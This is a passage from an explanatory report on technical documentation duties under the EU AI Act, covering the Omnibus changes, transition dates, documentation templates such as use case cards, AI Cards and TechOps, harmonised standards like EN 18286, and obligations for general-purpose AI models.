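The adopted Act kept most of what the 2021 draft required of providers, including the duty to store the technical documentation for ten years. Under one new heading in Annex IV, providers must explain why their performance measures suit the system. Legislators also relaxed the rule that training data be free of errors and complete, which now applies only "to the best extent possible". The Act also renames the organisation operating a system from "user" to "deployer".

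The 2024 Act allowed small and medium-sized enterprises to supply the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, and the Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million. The European Commission expected its simplification measures for small mid-caps to help a further 8,250 companies.

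A firm that chooses the simplified route must use a form written by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept the form. The Commission does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, and until it does, firms have only the full Annex IV to work from. The amended Article 11 still refers to all the elements of Annex IV, so the form will determine how much detail a small firm can leave out.

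A provider can avoid the full file if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk despite being used in an Annex III area. It then need only document that assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. The firm selling a tool that ranks job applicants probably could not do this, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

The law now does more to help providers get information that other companies hold. A supplier of a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information and technical access it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, apart from general-purpose AI models. The Omnibus also covers a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. The original provider must disclose known limitations and failures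 and hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. These rules don't help a provider learn how a supplier labelled its data if the supplier kept no record of it.

The Act also lets people affected by AI systems, whom few templates address, ask a deployer to explain the part a system played in a decision that significantly affects them. This applies to most kinds of Annex III system. Certain deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* reports that the Commission opened a consultation on a draft template for this assessment on 16 November 2026. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, is also recruiting deployers to test the draft on their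 own systems.

The template could record facts about a system's setting that its provider cannot know, such as who will be subject to it in a particular town. But the duty to complete it falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys the recruitment tool would not have to.

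The Omnibus moved the starting dates for high-risk systems and left the date for general-purpose AI models alone.

| Documentation duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

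Many systems will remain undocumented after these dates. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. The recruitment firm could launch its tool in November 2027 and need no Annex IV file until it made a significant change to the design. The exemption gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid calling any change significant. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

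The duties for AI in products may also shrink. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases, including those on technical documentation. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission will add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law.

### Three templates for complete systems

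Since the landscape review, researchers have designed templates around the AI Act. Three of these templates address the lack of information about complete systems in different ways. Isabelle Hupont, who led the coverage study, helped write the first two.

Use case cards, which Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues published in 2024, document what a system is for. They adapt a notation that software engineers use to show how people interact with a program. Each card has a diagram and a form that records the intended purpose and the people involved. For the recruitment tool, the diagram would show the recruiter, the applicant and the functions that concern each. The card is meant to let a reader work out the system's risk level under the Act.

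The designers developed the cards with EU policy experts and scientists, then validated them with 11 experts who were required to have a reasonable knowledge of the AI Act. The test therefore gives some evidence that specialists find the format useful, but it does not show whether a product manager who has never read the Act could fill in a card correctly. A card also does not cover most of Annex IV, since it is not meant to record how the provider trained or tested the system.

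AI Cards, also from 2024, cover more of the file. Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues designed each card to give an overview of one intended use of a system, combining technical specifications, the context of use and risk management. Each card has one version for people and one that software can read. The second is meant to help companies exchange documentation along a supply chain and update it when a system or the law changes. For example, if the supplier of the recruitment tool's scoring model reported a new limitation, software could find every card that mentioned the model.

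Golpayegani and colleagues illustrated the format with a system that monitors students during exams, and also conducted a survey. Exam monitoring is a good choice because it is a high-risk use in which the setting matters greatly. A student's disability or poor internet connection could make innocent behaviour look suspicious. However, a worked example by the designers shows only that the format can hold the information, not whether a company could gather it or an authority would accept the result.

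*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the three, returns to separate documents. It has templates for data, models and applications, and the application template covers the finished system in use. Lucaj and colleagues argue that existing templates do not both cover a system's whole life and meet the Act's requirements for technical documentation. This criticism applies to both earlier designs, though neither was meant to be a complete file. Use case cards concentrate on purpose, and AI Cards give an overview.

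Lucaj and colleagues tried each template on a real case. They used the data template for a set of images of skin tones made to test whether computer vision works fairly for different people, the model template for a neural network that picks out human silhouettes in photographs, and the application template for a construction site safety system that analyses live video and sensor readings. These trials were more demanding than an invented example because the documentation had to describe things that already existed. But each trial covered a different object, so they do not show whether the three templates produce a consistent file for a single system. In addition, no notified body or authority ruled on whether the files were sufficient.

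TechOps comes closest to what a provider needs for Article 11. A firm could still start with a use case card to settle the intended purpose and risk level, since those determine whether it needs the technical documentation. None of the three gives a presumption of conformity.

### The unfinished standards

Existing documentation approaches have not developed into harmonised standards, despite hopes that they would. Golpayegani and colleagues had noticed that the European Commission's first request to the standards bodies left out technical documentation. The Commission adopted a new request on 23 June 2025 to match the final Act. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference website, the European standards committee for AI is working in ten areas, which include risk management, datasets, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity but not technical documentation.

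Parts of the templates could still enter the standards indirectly. A standard on datasets could require much of what a datasheet records, and one on transparency could specify the contents of the instructions for use. The recruitment firm would then have to assemble its technical documentation from several standards, without a common format for checking that the file was complete.

These standards are also late. A schedule from the Council of the European Union gives April 2025 as the original deadline and August 2026 as the next, the month the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the standards bodies had met the second deadline, providers would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

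To save time, the standards organisations agreed in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry on the draft went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure "exceptional and temporary". When the vote is skipped, the committee leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it starts work on as soon as the standard is published. Providers get a standard sooner, but they will probably have to revise their procedures for the next version.

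The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management, meaning the policies and procedures by which a provider runs its development work. These procedures matter for documentation because someone in the company has to be responsible for collecting test reports and updating the file. The standard could help when an engineer is asked about crowdworkers' pay but has no access to the payroll. However, it deals with managing an organisation and does not provide a template for describing individual products.

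A standard does not gain legal effect just because the standards bodies publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, and only then submits its reference to the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that EN 18286 passed this stage on 14 October 2026. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 publications by the European AI committee and 35 still in development. Some of the 18 are technical reports, which offer guidance and carry no presumption of conformity.

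The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together, partly to avoid duplicate testing and documentation. A maker of medical devices already has to produce a single file covering both sets of rules, so a joint standard could save it considerable work. It would not help the recruitment firm, because its product isn't covered by any such product law.

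Commission guidance may settle some questions before the standards do. Under the draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May 2026, providers should record all intended and reasonably foreseeable uses in the technical documentation, according to Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*. Where several components jointly influence a decision, the provider must assess them as one system. For the recruitment tool, the firm would have to assess the text extraction, the scoring model and the cut-off rule together. The Commission must also publish a voluntary template for the post-market monitoring plan, another part of the Annex IV file, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

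### General-purpose AI models

The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems and had no separate duties for the models inside them. The adopted Act added duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. As a rough guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

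Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation on the model and its development, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also inform companies that build the model into their own systems about its capabilities and limitations, so that they can meet their own obligations. If the recruitment firm used a general-purpose model to score CVs, it would have a legal basis for expecting much of the information in a good model card, but it would still have to document the rest of the tool.

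Providers of open-source models are exempt from both sets unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This narrows the benefit for smaller companies, which may build on open-source models because they cost less. These companies must then rely on what the developer chose to include in the model card.

On 10 July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that providers may use to demonstrate compliance, though they may also choose another adequate method. The code has limited legal weight because the European Union specifies that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies using the model. This form is the nearest thing in EU practice to an officially endorsed model card.

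The public gets a much shorter document. Every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, covers the types of data, the main public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, among other things. A newspaper could check the list of domains to see whether a developer had drawn heavily on its website, but could not tell which articles were in the training data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so it is a poor substitute for a datasheet.

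The duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from one large initial training run as the same model. A version with a new name may therefore have the later deadline, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because that can depend on unpublished details of its training.

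Enforcement has so far relied mostly on talks between the AI Office and companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office expects to use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who object that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, an objection that applies to documentation generally. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

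### Data reuse and online platforms

The most relevant development for data reuse is in machine-readable formats, which the landscape review excluded from its search. In 2024 MLCommons, an industry consortium, released Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets. It builds on a vocabulary that search engines already read on web pages, so a company can find a dataset through a search and load it with standard software. Few of the 36 approaches aim at discoverability. Judging whether the data suit a new purpose is harder and still requires the kind of account that a datasheet gives. An extension to Croissant can record some of this information.

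For large online platforms, the EU has relied on reports required by the Digital Services Act. Platforms must publish the results of their risk assessments and independent audits, along with the steps they take to reduce the risks. The Omnibus makes these the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into a very large platform or search engine, and puts the Commission in charge of supervising such AI under the AI Act. These reports are better suited than a model card to harms that arise from a whole service. But a risk report covers many of a platform's functions, and need not describe each recommendation or moderation system in the detail that Annex IV requires for high-risk systems. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, when it may need that detail.
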